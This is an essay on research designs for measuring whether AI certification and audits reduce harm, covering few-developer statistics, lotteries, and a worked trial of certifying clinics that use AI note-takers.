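Even with a good count of harm, an evaluator has to decide which firms to compare, and a method that works for firms that deploy AI models can be useless for firms that develop them. Perhaps ten companies develop the most powerful models, and six companies signed the White House accord on the same day. Thousands of firms deploy those models, and they certify at different times, for different customers and under different state laws.

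### Ten developers and 210 possible groups

Suppose there are 10 developers, 6 of them join a certification scheme, and a year later the joiners have fewer incidents per million uses. A permutation test asks how often a random choice of six firms would produce a gap at least that large. The number of possible groups of six is

$$\binom{10}{6}=210$$

If the joiners are the six safest firms, only 1 of the 210 groups gives a gap that large. The one-sided p-value is then 1/210, or about 0.005, which is the smallest possible.

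Even a p-value below 5 percent is hard to reach. In a test based on the firms' ranks, the joiner must be the safer firm in at least 21 of the 24 possible pairs of a joiner and a non-joiner. If certification improved joiners' results by a full standard deviation, a large effect, we would expect the joiner to be safer in only about 18 pairs. If nine of the ten firms join, there are just 10 possible groups of joiners, so the smallest possible p-value is 10 percent. If all ten join, there are no non-joiners to compare them with.

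The calculation also assumes that firms joined at random. Suppose six of the ten developers are careful, and a careful firm's odds of joining are five times a careless firm's. If exactly six firms join, there is about a 10 percent chance that they are the six careful ones, compared with 0.5 percent if joining were random. In that case, the joiners would be the six safest firms even if certification did nothing.

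Adding a hundred small AI companies to the comparison wouldn't solve this. Alvarez, Ferman and Wüthrich (2025), in *Inference with few treated units*, simulated studies with 100 untreated units and a few treated ones. A standard test that should give a false positive 5 percent of the time did so 15 percent of the time with five treated units, and 84 percent of the time with one. The test uses only the treated units to estimate how much treated units vary, and a handful is too few for that. Its accuracy depends on the number of treated units, whatever their share of the total.

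Matching fails for developers because none has a close match. Microsoft and Amazon are about as large as the accord's signatories, but they sell the signatories' models. Comparing states whose laws start on different dates doesn't work either. California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws on frontier AI, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), but the same few developers sell in all three.

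### A synthetic developer

When only one unit changes and no other single unit resembles it, economists often use synthetic control, which combines several other units into a comparison. Abadie (2021) illustrates the method with a study of the economic cost of reunification to West Germany. The researchers compared West Germany with a blend of 42 percent Austria, 22 percent the United States, 16 percent Japan, 11 percent Switzerland and 9 percent the Netherlands. They chose the weights so that the blend resembled West Germany before 1990, then used it to estimate what would have happened without reunification.

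For a developer that joins a scheme, the estimated harm without certification is a weighted average of the harm at the developers that stayed out:

$$\hat Y_{1t}(0)=\sum_{j} w_j Y_{jt},\qquad w_j\ge 0,\quad \sum_j w_j=1$$

In this invented example, A joins, and a blend of half B and half C matches A's record exactly beforehand:

| Successful attacks per 1,000 attempts | A (joins) | B (stays out) | C (stays out) | Half B, half C |
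|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two years before | 30 | 40 | 20 | 30 |
| One year before | 24 | 32 | 16 | 24 |
| One year after | 15 | 28 | 12 | 20 |

The estimated effect is 15 − 20 = −5. To see whether chance could explain it, a researcher repeats the calculation, treating each non-joiner in turn as the joiner. With one joiner and four non-joiners, there are only five results to rank, so the p-value can't be lower than 1/5.

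A more serious problem is that the method needs a long and stable record before the change, as Abadie warns. Developers replace their models every few months, so two years of quarterly figures might describe four or five different models. With only eight figures to fit, a blend can match the joiner by luck and then predict badly.

Shocks that affect every developer equally don't bias the comparison, because they affect the blend too. But a new method of attack may get past one company's safeguards but not another's. If that happens soon after a company joins, the resulting difference looks like an effect of certification.

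A blend of firms that didn't sign is an even weaker comparison when the signatories all join at once. The accord's signatories joined after a summer of incidents that gave all of them other reasons to tighten their safeguards, and no blend can separate the effect of signing from whatever else happened to the largest developers that autumn. The companies most alike all signed, so none of them can serve as a comparison for the others. If the signatories already had the lowest rates of successful attacks, no average of the other firms could match them, because an average can't be lower than its lowest member.

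Abadie has two suggestions that would still improve a weak study. Researchers can publish the weights before they see the results, so that nobody can choose weights afterwards to get a favorable result. They can also track leading indicators, such as successful attacks in tests, instead of waiting for rare disasters. Even then, I would treat the result as a description of what happened rather than an estimate of what the accord caused.

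### Drawing lots inside one company

There are few developers, but one developer may have dozens of products. An outside auditor can't examine them all at once, so a lottery could set the order. If a company has 40 products and the auditor can examine 20 this year, the lottery could pick any of about 138 billion groups of 20, compared with 210 possible groups for the ten developers.

Products may share a model, a safety team and monitoring tools, so auditing some of them can also make the others safer. Suppose an audit prevents 3 incidents per million uses of the audited products. It also leads engineers to fix a fault in the shared model, which prevents 2 per million uses of the others. Comparing the two groups would give an effect of 1 per million instead of 3. Researchers can reduce this error by randomizing audits of things specific to one product, such as what an agent may do without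 asking, who reviews its actions and how quickly staff respond to complaints.

The company could also give every new model its normal tests, then randomly choose which models outsiders get an extra week to attack before release. Comparing the two groups would measure what the extra week adds. With twelve releases, there are 924 ways to choose six for the extra week, which is enough to test whether it has an effect but not to estimate the effect precisely. Auditors could also arrive in randomly chosen weeks, although the hospital inspections suggest that some of the improvement might vanish when they leave.

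The third choice is who does the audit. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal body that would accredit auditors and assign them to audits, funded by fees that companies opt into. If the clearinghouse assigned auditors by lottery, researchers could test whether some auditors find more faults than others and whether companies then fix those faults. In Gujarat, random assignment was part of the reform that got auditors to report honestly and plants to pollute less.

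These lotteries estimate how an audit affects a product. They can't estimate the effect of a whole company joining a scheme, because its board, budget and public promises affect all its products at once. The company that agrees to take part may also be unusually open, so the results may not apply to its rivals. Even so, this is the only design here that could give a credible causal estimate for a frontier developer.

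### Comparing deployers that use the same model

There are enough deployers for matching and difference-in-differences, but many of them run on the same few models. When a provider updates its model, harm can rise or fall at thousands of deployers on the same day. If 300 deployers are spread evenly over three models and a tenth of the variation in harm lies between models, the formula from the hospital trials gives an effective sample of about 28.

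Bias is the bigger danger. In the next example, certification prevents 1 incident per million uses, and the provider of Model A also releases an update that prevents 4 per million at every firm that uses the model.

| Incidents per million uses (invented) | Certified, before and after | Uncertified, before and after | Difference in change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, updated | 10 → 5 | 12 → 8 | −1 |
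| Model B, not updated | 10 → 9 | 12 → 12 | −1 |

If 80 percent of certified firms use Model A but only 20 percent of uncertified firms do, the average change is −4.2 among certified firms and −0.8 among uncertified firms. Difference-in-differences then gives an estimate of −3.4, more than three times the true effect. Comparing only firms that use the same model recovers the true effect.

In a regression, this means a separate constant for every model in every month:

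$$Y_{imt}=\alpha_i+\lambda_{mt}+\tau D_{it}+\varepsilon_{imt}$$

Here α is a constant for each deployer i, λ absorbs whatever happened to users of model m in month t, and τ is the effect of certification. (Firms certify at different times, so a careful researcher would use one of the newer estimators, with the same rule about models.)

A deployer might switch to a safer model because an auditor told it to. That switch is a benefit of certification, but comparing only firms that now use the same model would leave it out of the estimate. Researchers should therefore group firms by the model they used before any of them certified.

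The approach fails if nearly every certified firm uses Model A and nearly every uncertified firm uses Model B. The study then has one treated cluster, however many firms are in it, and the simulations by Alvarez and colleagues apply again.

Matching on the model, the task and what the AI is allowed to do would remove a lot of the selection effect, probably more than matching factories on size and industry does. But it can't account for how careful a firm's manager is. Following the same firms over time removes the effect of that trait, as long as the manager stays. I would trust the two methods together much more than matching alone.

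Boyd and Manson point out that voluntary programs often have no clear starting date, because firms enter at different times and begin different projects. AI certificates carry a date, but the date when preparation began is harder to find, and new laws can make it even less clear. Colorado passed an AI law in 2024 and replaced it in May 2026, weeks before it was due to start (Morrison Foerster, 2026). Some firms may have made improvements for the original law, which never took effect. If they certified later that year, a comparison with a spring 2026 baseline would miss part of what they had done.

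### Requirements from states, customers and insurers

Firms that certify because someone else required it provide better evidence of certification's effect than volunteers do, provided the requirement changed nothing else. State laws usually change other things too. *Trump tried to block state AI regulations. Some are forging ahead* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that states were increasingly regulating AI despite the president's warning, so there will be many different start dates to compare. An Illinois law on AI in employment took effect on January 1, 2026. Connecticut's new obligations began on October 1, according to *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026).

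Colorado's replacement law is due to start on January 1, 2027, unless a lawsuit by xAI delays it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) describes its requirements for transparency, documentation and consumer rights when automated tools affect important decisions. Any of these could reduce harm at a firm that never certifies. A comparison of Colorado with a similar state would be a reasonable way to study the law, but a poor way to study certification. (Researchers should also take the dates from the laws themselves. AI Law Tracker, a compliance website, listed the repealed Colorado act as due to start in January 2027.)

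A customer's requirement is more promising. Microsoft's *Supplier Security & Privacy Assurance (SSPA) Program Guide* (2026) requires every supplier of AI systems to provide independent assurance. The supplier can either have an assessor check it against Microsoft's AI rules or submit an ISO 42001 certificate. Microsoft's purchasing software blocks new work for suppliers that don't comply, so the requirement should lead many firms to get independent assurance that they would not otherwise have sought.

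However, suppliers choose which kinds of work they want approval for, and a careless one may avoid AI work or stop selling to Microsoft. Researchers should define the group as the firms that sold AI to Microsoft before the requirement began, and keep them in it whatever they did next. They could compare those firms with similar ones that supplied other large companies.

Microsoft also has rules on security, privacy and reporting data incidents, which could change how much harm occurs or how much is reported. Suppose 60 percent of its AI suppliers get certified, compared with 20 percent of similar firms. The instrument formula divides the difference in harm between the two groups by the difference in their certification rates, 0.40. If the other rules prevent 1 incident per million uses, the formula therefore overstates the effect of certification by 2.5 incidents per million uses. Suppliers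 also choose and pay their own assessors, so the design could measure the effect of a customer requiring certification under present arrangements, but it would be weak evidence about the effect of a strict audit.

An insurer could create a better comparison by telling all its AI customers that they will need a certificate at their next renewal. Policies renew in different months, often just because firms first bought them in different months. Firms that renew in January would need the certificate up to 11 months before firms that renew in December, and both groups would have the same kind of insurance throughout. Comparing firms whose insurer demands a certificate with uninsured firms would be misleading, because insurance can itself reduce harm or encourage carelessness, as Trout (2025) explains in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*

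Comparing firms by renewal month is close to running a lottery, and it takes only a database query. Researchers have less than a year before the requirement applies to the last firms, and some firms may prepare early or switch insurers. Researchers should keep firms that switch in the group set by their original renewal month. I don't know of an AI insurer that has introduced a requirement this way, but one that planned to could set up a useful study by keeping good records.

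### Pass marks and unlimited retakes

Researchers could compare firms just above and just below a certificate's numerical pass mark, but the comparison is less reliable if firms can raise their scores without becoming safer. This may be a problem for a badge from the Cloud Security Alliance (2025), an industry group. Companies earn it when their answers to a questionnaire about AI security get a passing score from the group's AI grader. This level involves no third-party audit, according to *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI*, so a company can improve its score by writing better answers.

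A firm that fails may also be able to resubmit. In the earlier version for cloud computing, members of the Cloud Security Alliance could resubmit as often as they liked, and non-members up to 10 times. A firm with a 50 percent chance of passing on each attempt would have a 99.9 percent chance of passing within 10 attempts. If the AI version works the same way, the firms left just below the pass mark are mainly those that stopped resubmitting.

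Using each firm's first score would prevent this kind of sorting, but retakes would still weaken the comparison. If all firms just above the pass mark get the badge and 95 percent of those just below get it a month later, the first score hardly affects who has one. To find out whether its badge works, a certifier could make firms wait a year before retaking the test and give researchers every firm's first score, including failing scores. At present the alliance shares each company's detailed scores only with that company.

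*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) proposes a performance cutoff. A public authority would set an acceptable probability of failure, and the developer would use statistical tests to show that its system stayed below that limit. The paper tries this on automatic emergency braking. A cutoff study needs results that depend partly on luck, as measured failure rates do. However, the developer would run the tests and might repeat them until the system passed. The design would be much more credible if an outside tester ran a fixed number of trials.

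Cutoffs won't work for comparing frontier developers, whoever runs the test. With ten companies, there might be one on each side of the line.

### Changing the rules for firms that already belong

When a program adds a rule for existing members, as Responsible Care did with audits, researchers can study the rule's effect without having to account for why those members joined. But the change has to be large enough to have a measurable effect. Microsoft revised its supplier rules on March 30, 2026, but Schellman's *Microsoft DPR v12* (2026) explains that the new version mostly consolidated or refined the AI requirements. The total number of requirements fell from 67 to 63. This revision is unlikely to produce a visible change in the number of incidents.

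An earlier version is more interesting because, as the audit firm Schellman described it, it required ISO 42001 certification only for suppliers with sensitive uses of AI. The 2026 guide lets suppliers choose an independent assessment instead. Researchers could compare suppliers with and without sensitive uses across these changes, though harm from sensitive uses may follow a different trend anyway.

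A certifier that planned to add surprise tests for all its members could run a much cleaner experiment by drawing lots to decide which half starts in spring and which in autumn. This would show what surprise tests add to a certificate, which is a narrower question than whether certificates work but a useful one for the people who design them. The certifier would have to impose the tests, because the selection problem returns when companies choose to add a higher level to their existing certificate, as Microsoft and Zendesk did with the Cloud Security Alliance.

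The accord's promise of outside auditors is a rule change for developers, since it adds audits to a pledge that had none. Researchers could compare the companies before and after the change, but all six face the same deadline, so there is no good comparison group.

### Queues, and the objection to lotteries

Officials can run an experiment on a voluntary program by drawing lots for an offer of help, or for places in the queue when there aren't enough auditors. Boyd and Manson argue that experiments are ill-suited to voluntary programs, because nobody can assign a firm to volunteer and governments don't like to exclude eligible firms. Both points are correct, but neither rules out these lotteries.

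Shortages of assessors are likely. Consultations by the European Commission found delays in designating the bodies that are supposed to assess high-risk AI systems under the AI Act. If firms have to queue for certification, the queue is useful for research only if the order is random. If the certifier takes firms in the order they applied, the most eager go first, and they may be safer than the others or may have just had an accident.

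AI researchers already run randomized trials. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) sets out 33 guidelines for trials that give some people access to AI and withhold it from others. A trial of certification has to randomize firms instead, and it needs far more people to cooperate. According to the guidelines, policymakers can't combine studies that define or measure their outcomes differently. This applies to certification trials too, so certifiers should agree on what counts as an incident before they start.

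### When misuse moves to another provider

Every firm-level design above can mislead when harm moves between firms. For example, if certified providers refuse to write scam emails, a scammer can try an uncertified provider.

Suppose five certified and five uncertified providers of similar size have 1,000 successful scams a month between them. Certification works as intended, and the certified providers stop 400 scams, but all 400 scammers then succeed elsewhere.

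| Successful scams a month (invented) | Certified providers | Uncertified providers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |
| After | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Change | −400 | +400 | 0 |

The certified providers can truthfully announce a two-thirds reduction in scams. Difference-in-differences makes the effect look even larger, because scams fell by 400 at the certified providers and rose by 400 at the others, and (−400) − (+400) = −800. This counts the displaced scams twice. A lottery between providers would produce the same error.

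If a share d of the blocked scammers move, the true reduction is 400 × (1 − d) scams a month. At d = 0.75 that is 100, which may well be worth having, but the comparison gives −400 − 300 = −700.

Abadie's rule against interference covers this problem. In the West German case, reunification may have drawn investment away from Austria, which was part of the blend. That would have made the estimated cost of reunification too small. Displaced misuse also makes the comparison group worse, but because certification is supposed to reduce harm, its estimated benefit is too large.

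To detect displacement, researchers have to count harm across the whole market, including models that people download and run themselves. They should group the data by victim or kind of misuse rather than by provider. For instance, if a certificate covers voice-cloning fraud but not fake invoices, researchers could ask banks how losses from each changed, whichever model the criminals used. Criminals might switch from one kind of fraud to the other, so researchers should also check the banks' total fraud losses. Investigators could also follow the people behind banned accounts and see how many turn up at another provider.

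Preventing accidents in one place is less likely to shift them elsewhere than preventing crimes is. When one hospital avoids misreading a scan, that doesn't cause another hospital to misread one. But a certified vendor might turn away a risky job that an uncertified vendor then accepts, in which case researchers should follow the customer who wanted the job done.

### Ranking the designs

The first nine rows list designs from best to worst for deployers. Synthetic control and lotteries inside a firm come last because they are mainly relevant to developers.

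| Design | Where the variation could come from | Developers | Deployers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery between firms | Audit queue or random offer of help | Too few firms | Best |
| Insurer's new requirement | Different renewal months | Too few firms | Very good, but short |
| Rule change for members | New tests, phased in by date | All affected at once | Good for judging the new rule |
| Difference-in-differences | Different joining dates | Same-day signing defeats it | Good among users of the same model |
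| Customer's new requirement | Microsoft's suppliers | Too few firms | Fair |
| Cutoff | Pass mark on a scored test | Too few near the line | Poor until certifiers limit retakes |
| State laws | Different starting dates | Laws reach the same developers | Poor for certification, fair for the law |
| Matching alone | Similar uncertified firms | No close matches | Weak |
| Simple comparison | Members and non-members | Misleading | Misleading |
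| Synthetic control | Blend of non-joiners | Weak | Rarely needed |
| Lottery inside a firm | Which products, when, by whom | Best available | Useful at large firms |

I rank the lottery highest because chance decides which firms go first, so researchers don't have to guess why firms joined. Renewal months come next because they are nearly arbitrary, though a year may be too short to see much effect. A phased rule change is better than ordinary difference-in-differences because the certifier sets the date, whereas a firm that picks its own date may be reacting to an accident or a new manager. Microsoft's requirement ranks lower because it comes with so many other requirements.

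The cutoff design could rise to second or third if certifiers changed their retake rules. For developers, I would rank lotteries inside the company first and synthetic control a distant second. I wouldn't use the other designs to estimate an effect.

### The case for not waiting

Some people will object that audits shouldn't have to wait for this evidence, since we inspect bridges without first asking for a randomized trial. AI could do serious harm before anyone finishes a trial, and by then the models in the trial will be obsolete. A comparison of ten developers may never give a clear answer, so insisting on one before requiring audits amounts to never requiring them.

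I think this argument is mostly right about developers. No outcome study will settle whether certification prevents a catastrophe at a handful of companies, so governments will have to decide from other evidence, such as whether auditors find serious faults and whether companies fix them. In the meantime, lotteries inside companies can improve the audits.

But a certificate can also do damage. CDT warns that badly designed assessment could overlook the most important risks, or protect AI companies more than people. A weak scheme may reassure customers and take the place of a better law. Once firms have paid for certificates and auditors have built businesses on them, it will be harder to admit that the certificates don't work.

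It is usually possible to certify deployers and test whether certification reduces harm at the same time. If 200 firms apply and auditors can handle only 100 this year, the other 100 have to wait anyway. Choosing the order by lottery makes the two groups comparable without increasing the average wait.

A lottery can still prevent fewer incidents than the sensible alternative, which may be to audit the riskiest firms first. Suppose half of the 200 firms would have 10 incidents each this year and the other half 4, and an audit prevents a fifth of a firm's incidents. Auditing the riskier half prevents 200 incidents, while auditing a random half prevents about 140. The lottery therefore prevents about 60 fewer incidents if officials can tell which firms are risky, but there is no such loss if they can't. A reasonable compromise is to immediately audit the firms that everyone agrees are dangerous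 and draw lots among the rest.

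## A worked trial of certification among firms that deploy AI

Clinics that use AI note-takers would suit a lottery of this kind, because there are thousands of clinics and a reviewer can check a note against a recording of what was said. The software, often called an AI scribe, listens to a consultation and drafts the note for the patient's record. Ontario approved 20 such products for its doctors. Ars Technica's *Your doctor’s AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds* (2026) reports that all 20 had accuracy problems when testers gave them the same two simulated consultations. Canadian Healthcare Technology (2026) reported that 11 of the 20 vendors had not sent in the outside reports or security certificate that the province required.

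The trial below would test whether certifying clinics reduces serious errors in their records. Its numbers, including the error rates, take-up and costs, are invented, but the results of named studies are real.

### Who enters, and what the offer is

A clinic can enter if it has used the same scribe for three months and has not received or applied for an AI certificate. A chain of clinics enters as a single unit, because its managers would pass on whatever one branch learned. Every clinic agrees before the draw to let outsiders review its notes, whichever group it is assigned to, because clinics told to wait might refuse if asked afterwards.

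The researchers then sort the clinics into sets by product and underlying model, and a computer picks half of each set. A supplier's model updates reach both halves. There should be few sets, since *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) found that almost all the AI agents it covered run on models from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families.

Clinics in the first half get free certification now, which consists of help from an adviser, an outside audit and the certification mark. The other half get the same offer 18 months later, but may buy their own certificate in the meantime. Britain's funded Cyber Essentials program is a model for the offer. Innovate UK Business Connect's *NCSC Funded Cyber Essentials Programme* describes about 20 hours of remote help followed by a hands-on technical check.

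Counting starts six months after the draw, so that clinics have time to certify, and lasts a year.

### Looking equally hard in both groups

The closest real trial shows why a study of certification should measure more than compliance with the certifier's own standards. King, Powell-Jackson and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of a multifaceted intervention to improve clinical quality of care*, randomly assigned 237 private health facilities in Tanzania to a certification program with training and mentoring, or to an assessment alone. After about two years, facilities in the program scored 4.4 points higher out of 100 on the certifier's standards. But the researchers also sent actors with scripted symptoms to the facilities, and program facilities treated 27 percent of them correctly, compared with 29 percent at the others.

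The main outcome of the scribe trial is the number of serious errors in 200 real notes per clinic. The researchers choose 50 notes at random from each quarter. Two outside clinicians compare each note with the recording, without knowing which group the clinic is in, and a third settles disagreements. They read the note the doctor signed, because the doctor may have corrected the draft. An error counts as serious if it could harm a patient, such as a wrong dose or an allergy that nobody mentioned.

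*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* reports that doctors checked 356 of their 7,545 AI-drafted notes for four kinds of error and scored each error from 0 to 5 for potential harm. The trial could easily use a similar scale, but outsiders would need to apply it, because staff at a newly certified clinic may read their own notes more carefully or more generously.

Each clinic also gets four visits from actors, on dates it doesn't know. The visits give a second measure that doesn't depend on which recordings a clinic kept. If certified clinics look better in the note review but no better on the visits, missing recordings are a likely reason. The Tanzanian facilities agreed to such visits in advance, and a follow-up survey suggested they had spotted about 5 percent of the actors.

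### How many clinics it takes

Suppose reviewers find 2.0 serious errors a year in an uncertified clinic's sample, and certification cuts that by 30 percent, to 1.4. Sixty percent of the offered clinics certify, and so do 10 percent of the waiting ones. The average number of errors in each group is then

$$\text{Offered: }0.6\times1.4+0.4\times2.0=1.64$$
$$\text{Waiting: }0.1\times1.4+0.9\times2.0=1.94$$

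The trial has to detect a difference of 0.30. How hard that is depends on how much the counts vary from clinic to clinic. If every clinic had the same underlying error rate, the variance would equal the mean, m. Some clinics are worse than others, so the counts spread out more. A common model for this, the negative binomial, adds a term that grows with the square of the mean, as *Sample size calculations for skewed distributions* sets out. Here the variance is m + 0.5m²:

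$$\text{Offered: }1.64+0.5\times1.64^2=2.985$$
$$\text{Waiting: }1.94+0.5\times1.94^2=3.822$$

Researchers usually accept a 5 percent risk of a false positive and want an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect (the power). For a two-sided test, these choices contribute the values 1.96 and 0.84 from the bell curve. The number of clinics needed in each group is

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\times(2.985+3.822)}{0.30^2}=\frac{7.84\times6.807}{0.09}\approx593$$

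If every offered clinic certified and no waiting clinic did, the averages would be 1.4 and 2.0, the variances 2.38 and 4.00, and the difference 0.60:

$$n=\frac{7.84\times(2.38+4.00)}{0.60^2}\approx139$$

So imperfect take-up more than quadruples the trial. World Bank's *Power Calculations 101* gives the rule of thumb: the sample grows with the inverse square of the gap in take-up, so a gap of 0.50 needs four times as many firms. (The extra here comes from the slightly larger variances.)

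The figure of 593 is fragile. Each row below changes one assumption and leaves the rest alone.

| Change | Clinics needed per group |
|---|---|
| None | 593 |
| 80 percent of offered clinics certify | 289 |
| A third of offered clinics certify | 2,897 |
| Certification cuts errors by 20 percent | 1,409 |
| Every clinic has the same underlying error rate | 312 |
| Clinics differ more (variance m + m²) | 874 |
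| Better software halves errors at every clinic | 905 |

A 30 percent cut is optimistic. The American study of workplace-safety certificates estimated a 20 percent cut, and random government inspections reduced injuries by about 9 percent. J-PAL's *Power calculations*, a guide from a network of researchers who run randomized trials, warns that published studies tend to give optimistic effect sizes and advises being pessimistic about take-up.

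Ignoring the differences between clinics would also be a serious mistake. *Temperature-controlled Laminar Airflow* describes an asthma trial that ignored them when it planned for at least 222 patients. A later calculation in that paper put the number at more than 444.

### Will enough clinics say yes?

Take-up of 60 percent may be too hopeful. What Works Growth's *Lessons for business support schemes from a large RCT in the UK* reports that a British program offered thousands of small firms a voucher for half the cost of business advice, up to £2,000, and only one in three used it. When the Behavioural Insights Team helped advertise a free website security scan in a newsletter to more than 85,000 small-business members, under 1 percent signed up. The follow-up trial had 115 firms, too few to support a clear conclusion.

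But large trials with firms are possible. The voucher program was offered to 15,207 randomly selected firms, and Nunez-Chaim, Overman and Riom found in *Does subsidising business advice improve firm performance?* that it raised turnover by 8.2 percent, but only in the short term. They also showed that matching would have given biased estimates of the program's effect, which is a good reason to run a lottery despite the extra effort.

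The World Bank's remedy for low take-up is to advertise first and draw lots only among firms that apply. Applicants have already shown that they want the certificate, so 80 percent might accept it, in which case 289 clinics per group would be enough. But some applicants won't wait, and the result would apply less well to firms that didn't apply. A pilot offering certification to 50 clinics could at least distinguish 60 percent take-up from a third before anyone paid for the full trial.

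### Deciding the analysis in advance

Before the draw, the researchers publish the main outcome they will measure, the definition of a serious error and the statistical model. They compare all the clinics offered certification with all those on the waiting list, whether or not each clinic became certified, and adjust for the underlying AI model and for errors in notes from before the trial.

A security trial with 1,262 organizations in Asia shows why these rules matter. In *Information Disclosure and Security Vulnerability Awareness*, Zhuang, Choi and colleagues sent half of the organizations reports on the spam and phishing sites coming from their networks, and measured the results from outside. Spam fell significantly. Phishing didn't fall overall, but the trial found weak evidence of a fall among firms that don't host websites for others. It's usually possible to find a success among several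 outcomes and subgroups, so it helps to name the main outcome beforehand. The analysis also dropped 66 organizations that never received an email, along with their partners in the control group. Dropping the partners limits the bias, but firms with dead contact addresses may well be worse run, and the result no longer covers them.

Registration is useful only if it happens before the trial starts. The AEA RCT Registry (2020) lists a trial of cybersecurity training for small firms in Dorset, England, that started in April 2020 but did not appear on the registry until October.

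### From 0.30 to 0.60, and whom it describes

If the trial finds the expected difference of 0.30, dividing by the gap in certification gives the effect on clinics that certified because of the offer:

$$\frac{1.94-1.64}{0.60-0.10}=\frac{0.30}{0.50}=0.60$$

That is 0.60 fewer serious errors in 200 notes, or about 30 fewer a year at a clinic that writes 10,000 notes annually. The 95 percent interval would still be wide, from about 0.18 to 1.02 fewer errors in 200 notes, or between 9 and 51 percent of the errors. A trial of this size can show that certification reduces serious errors, but it can't estimate the reduction precisely.

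If some clinics used the adviser's help and then skipped the audit, 0.60 is too high. The 0.30 would still be right, and it is more useful to a government deciding whether to make the offer.

The 0.60 applies to the half of clinics that the offer persuaded, not to the eager 10 percent or the 40 percent that refused. Those that refused might have gained more, because badly managed firms may not know they are badly managed and so may be least likely to take up help, as David McKenzie points out in the World Bank's *Take-up and the Inverse-Square Rule for Power Calculations Revisited*.

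The trial also doesn't show whether certifying frontier developers would reduce harm. Certification mostly affects how a clinic's staff set up the software and check the notes, whereas for a developer it would have to affect how the company trains and releases a model.

### A third group that gets help without the audit

A positive result wouldn't show which part of the certificate worked. To find out, the researchers add a third group, which gets the same adviser for the same 20 hours but no audit and no mark. Suppose help alone cuts errors by 20 percent. Ten percent of this group certify anyway, and another 50 percent use the help:

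$$0.1\times1.4+0.5\times1.6+0.4\times2.0=1.74$$

| Group | Errors per clinic | Difference from the group above |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting | 1.94 | – |
| Help only | 1.74 | −0.20 |
| Help, audit and mark | 1.64 | −0.10 |

In this example, preparation accounts for two-thirds of the reduction in errors and the audit for the rest, but proving this would take a much larger trial. Detecting the audit's effect of 0.10 fewer errors with 80 percent power takes about 4,890 clinics per group. With 593 per group, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from 0.30 fewer errors to 0.10 more, so the audit could have a large benefit or none.

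A third group of 593 is therefore worth adding mainly if people suspect that help alone does nothing. If they are right, the difference between the last two groups would be 0.30, which the trial could detect. A scheme that already has many thousands of members could run the larger version. Other schemes would do better to treat the third group as a rough guide and also look at what auditors find wrong at clinics that have just had 20 hours of help.

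### Updates and dropouts

The scribes will be updated during the trial, and although the updates reach both groups, they can still reduce the trial's statistical power. If a new model halves errors everywhere, there are fewer errors to count, and the trial needs 905 clinics per group to detect the same 30 percent reduction. The researchers can respond by reviewing more notes. In the original design, reviewing 400 notes per clinic instead of 200 would reduce the number of clinics needed per group from 593 to 437.

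Reviewers should record the software version behind every note, and keep each clinic in its original set even if it switches products. Results can also become outdated. Canadian Healthcare Technology reported that Will Falk, a consultant in Toronto, objected to the Ontario findings because the tests were several years old and better systems had since appeared. The percentage cut may hold for the next model if certification works by getting doctors to read notes before signing them, but it probably won't if certification works by fixing one product's settings.

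Some clinics will close or withdraw, which can bias the comparison if one group loses more of them. In Tanzania, King and colleagues lost seven facilities from the program group and two from the comparison group. Suppose the scribe trial loses an extra 4 percent of the clinics offered certification, and these would have had 5 errors each. The true average for the offered group would be 0.96 × 1.64 + 0.04 × 5 = 1.77, and the real difference would be 0.17 instead of 0.30. The researchers should recruit about 660 clinics per group to allow for losses of 10 percent, and publish how many errors the missing clinics would need to have had to erase the result. If a clinic stops using its scribe but stays open, the actors can keep visiting it.

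### Money, and the people in the waiting group

If certification with help costs $8,000 per clinic and a year of review and visits costs $3,000 per clinic, the two-group trial costs about $9 million, including the certificates that waiting clinics get at the end. That is a lot for a research grant, but it is only about 6 percent of the $160 million a government would spend to certify 20,000 clinics.

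Finding enough testers may be harder than finding the money. AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* describes a Singapore scheme that pairs firms using AI with outside testers, and whose pilot included a tool for summarizing medical reports. *Singapore to certify private sector AI testing firms* (Roy Choudhury, 2026) reports that the scheme had tested 30 applications in about 15 months by May 2026. At that rate of two a month, testing 1,186 clinics would take 49 years. The comparison is a little unfair, because most of those firms needed tests built for their own product, while the clinics would all get the same test. AI could do a first pass through the notes if humans check its accuracy and the same version is used for both groups throughout.

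The waiting clinics lose nothing they already had, and they can still buy a certificate. According to the AEA RCT Registry, British firms that missed out on a voucher could also still use the marketplace of advisers. Patients need more protection than clinics do. They must consent to the use of their recordings, and a reviewer who finds a dangerous error in either group must tell the clinic at once. Those warnings will prevent some harm in the waiting group and make certification look slightly less effective, but protecting patients justifies that bias.

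### A cheaper version that only moves the dates

A certifier with a few hundred applicants could skip the free offer and assign audit dates by lottery. Half the clinics would have their audit now and half in six months, and reviewers would compare the two groups' notes from those six months. The clinics would pay their usual fees, so the researchers would pay only for the review. The UK government's *Evaluation of Help to Grow* (2026) similarly compared firms that joined a management-training program early with firms that joined later, though those firms chose their own dates.

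If certification cut errors by the full 30 percent straight away, and everyone kept to their dates, this version would need about 213 clinics per group. But clinics waiting for an audit have probably started preparing. If the audit itself adds only a 10 percent cut, the number rises to about 2,200. The certifier can limit early preparation by telling clinics their dates only a few weeks ahead.
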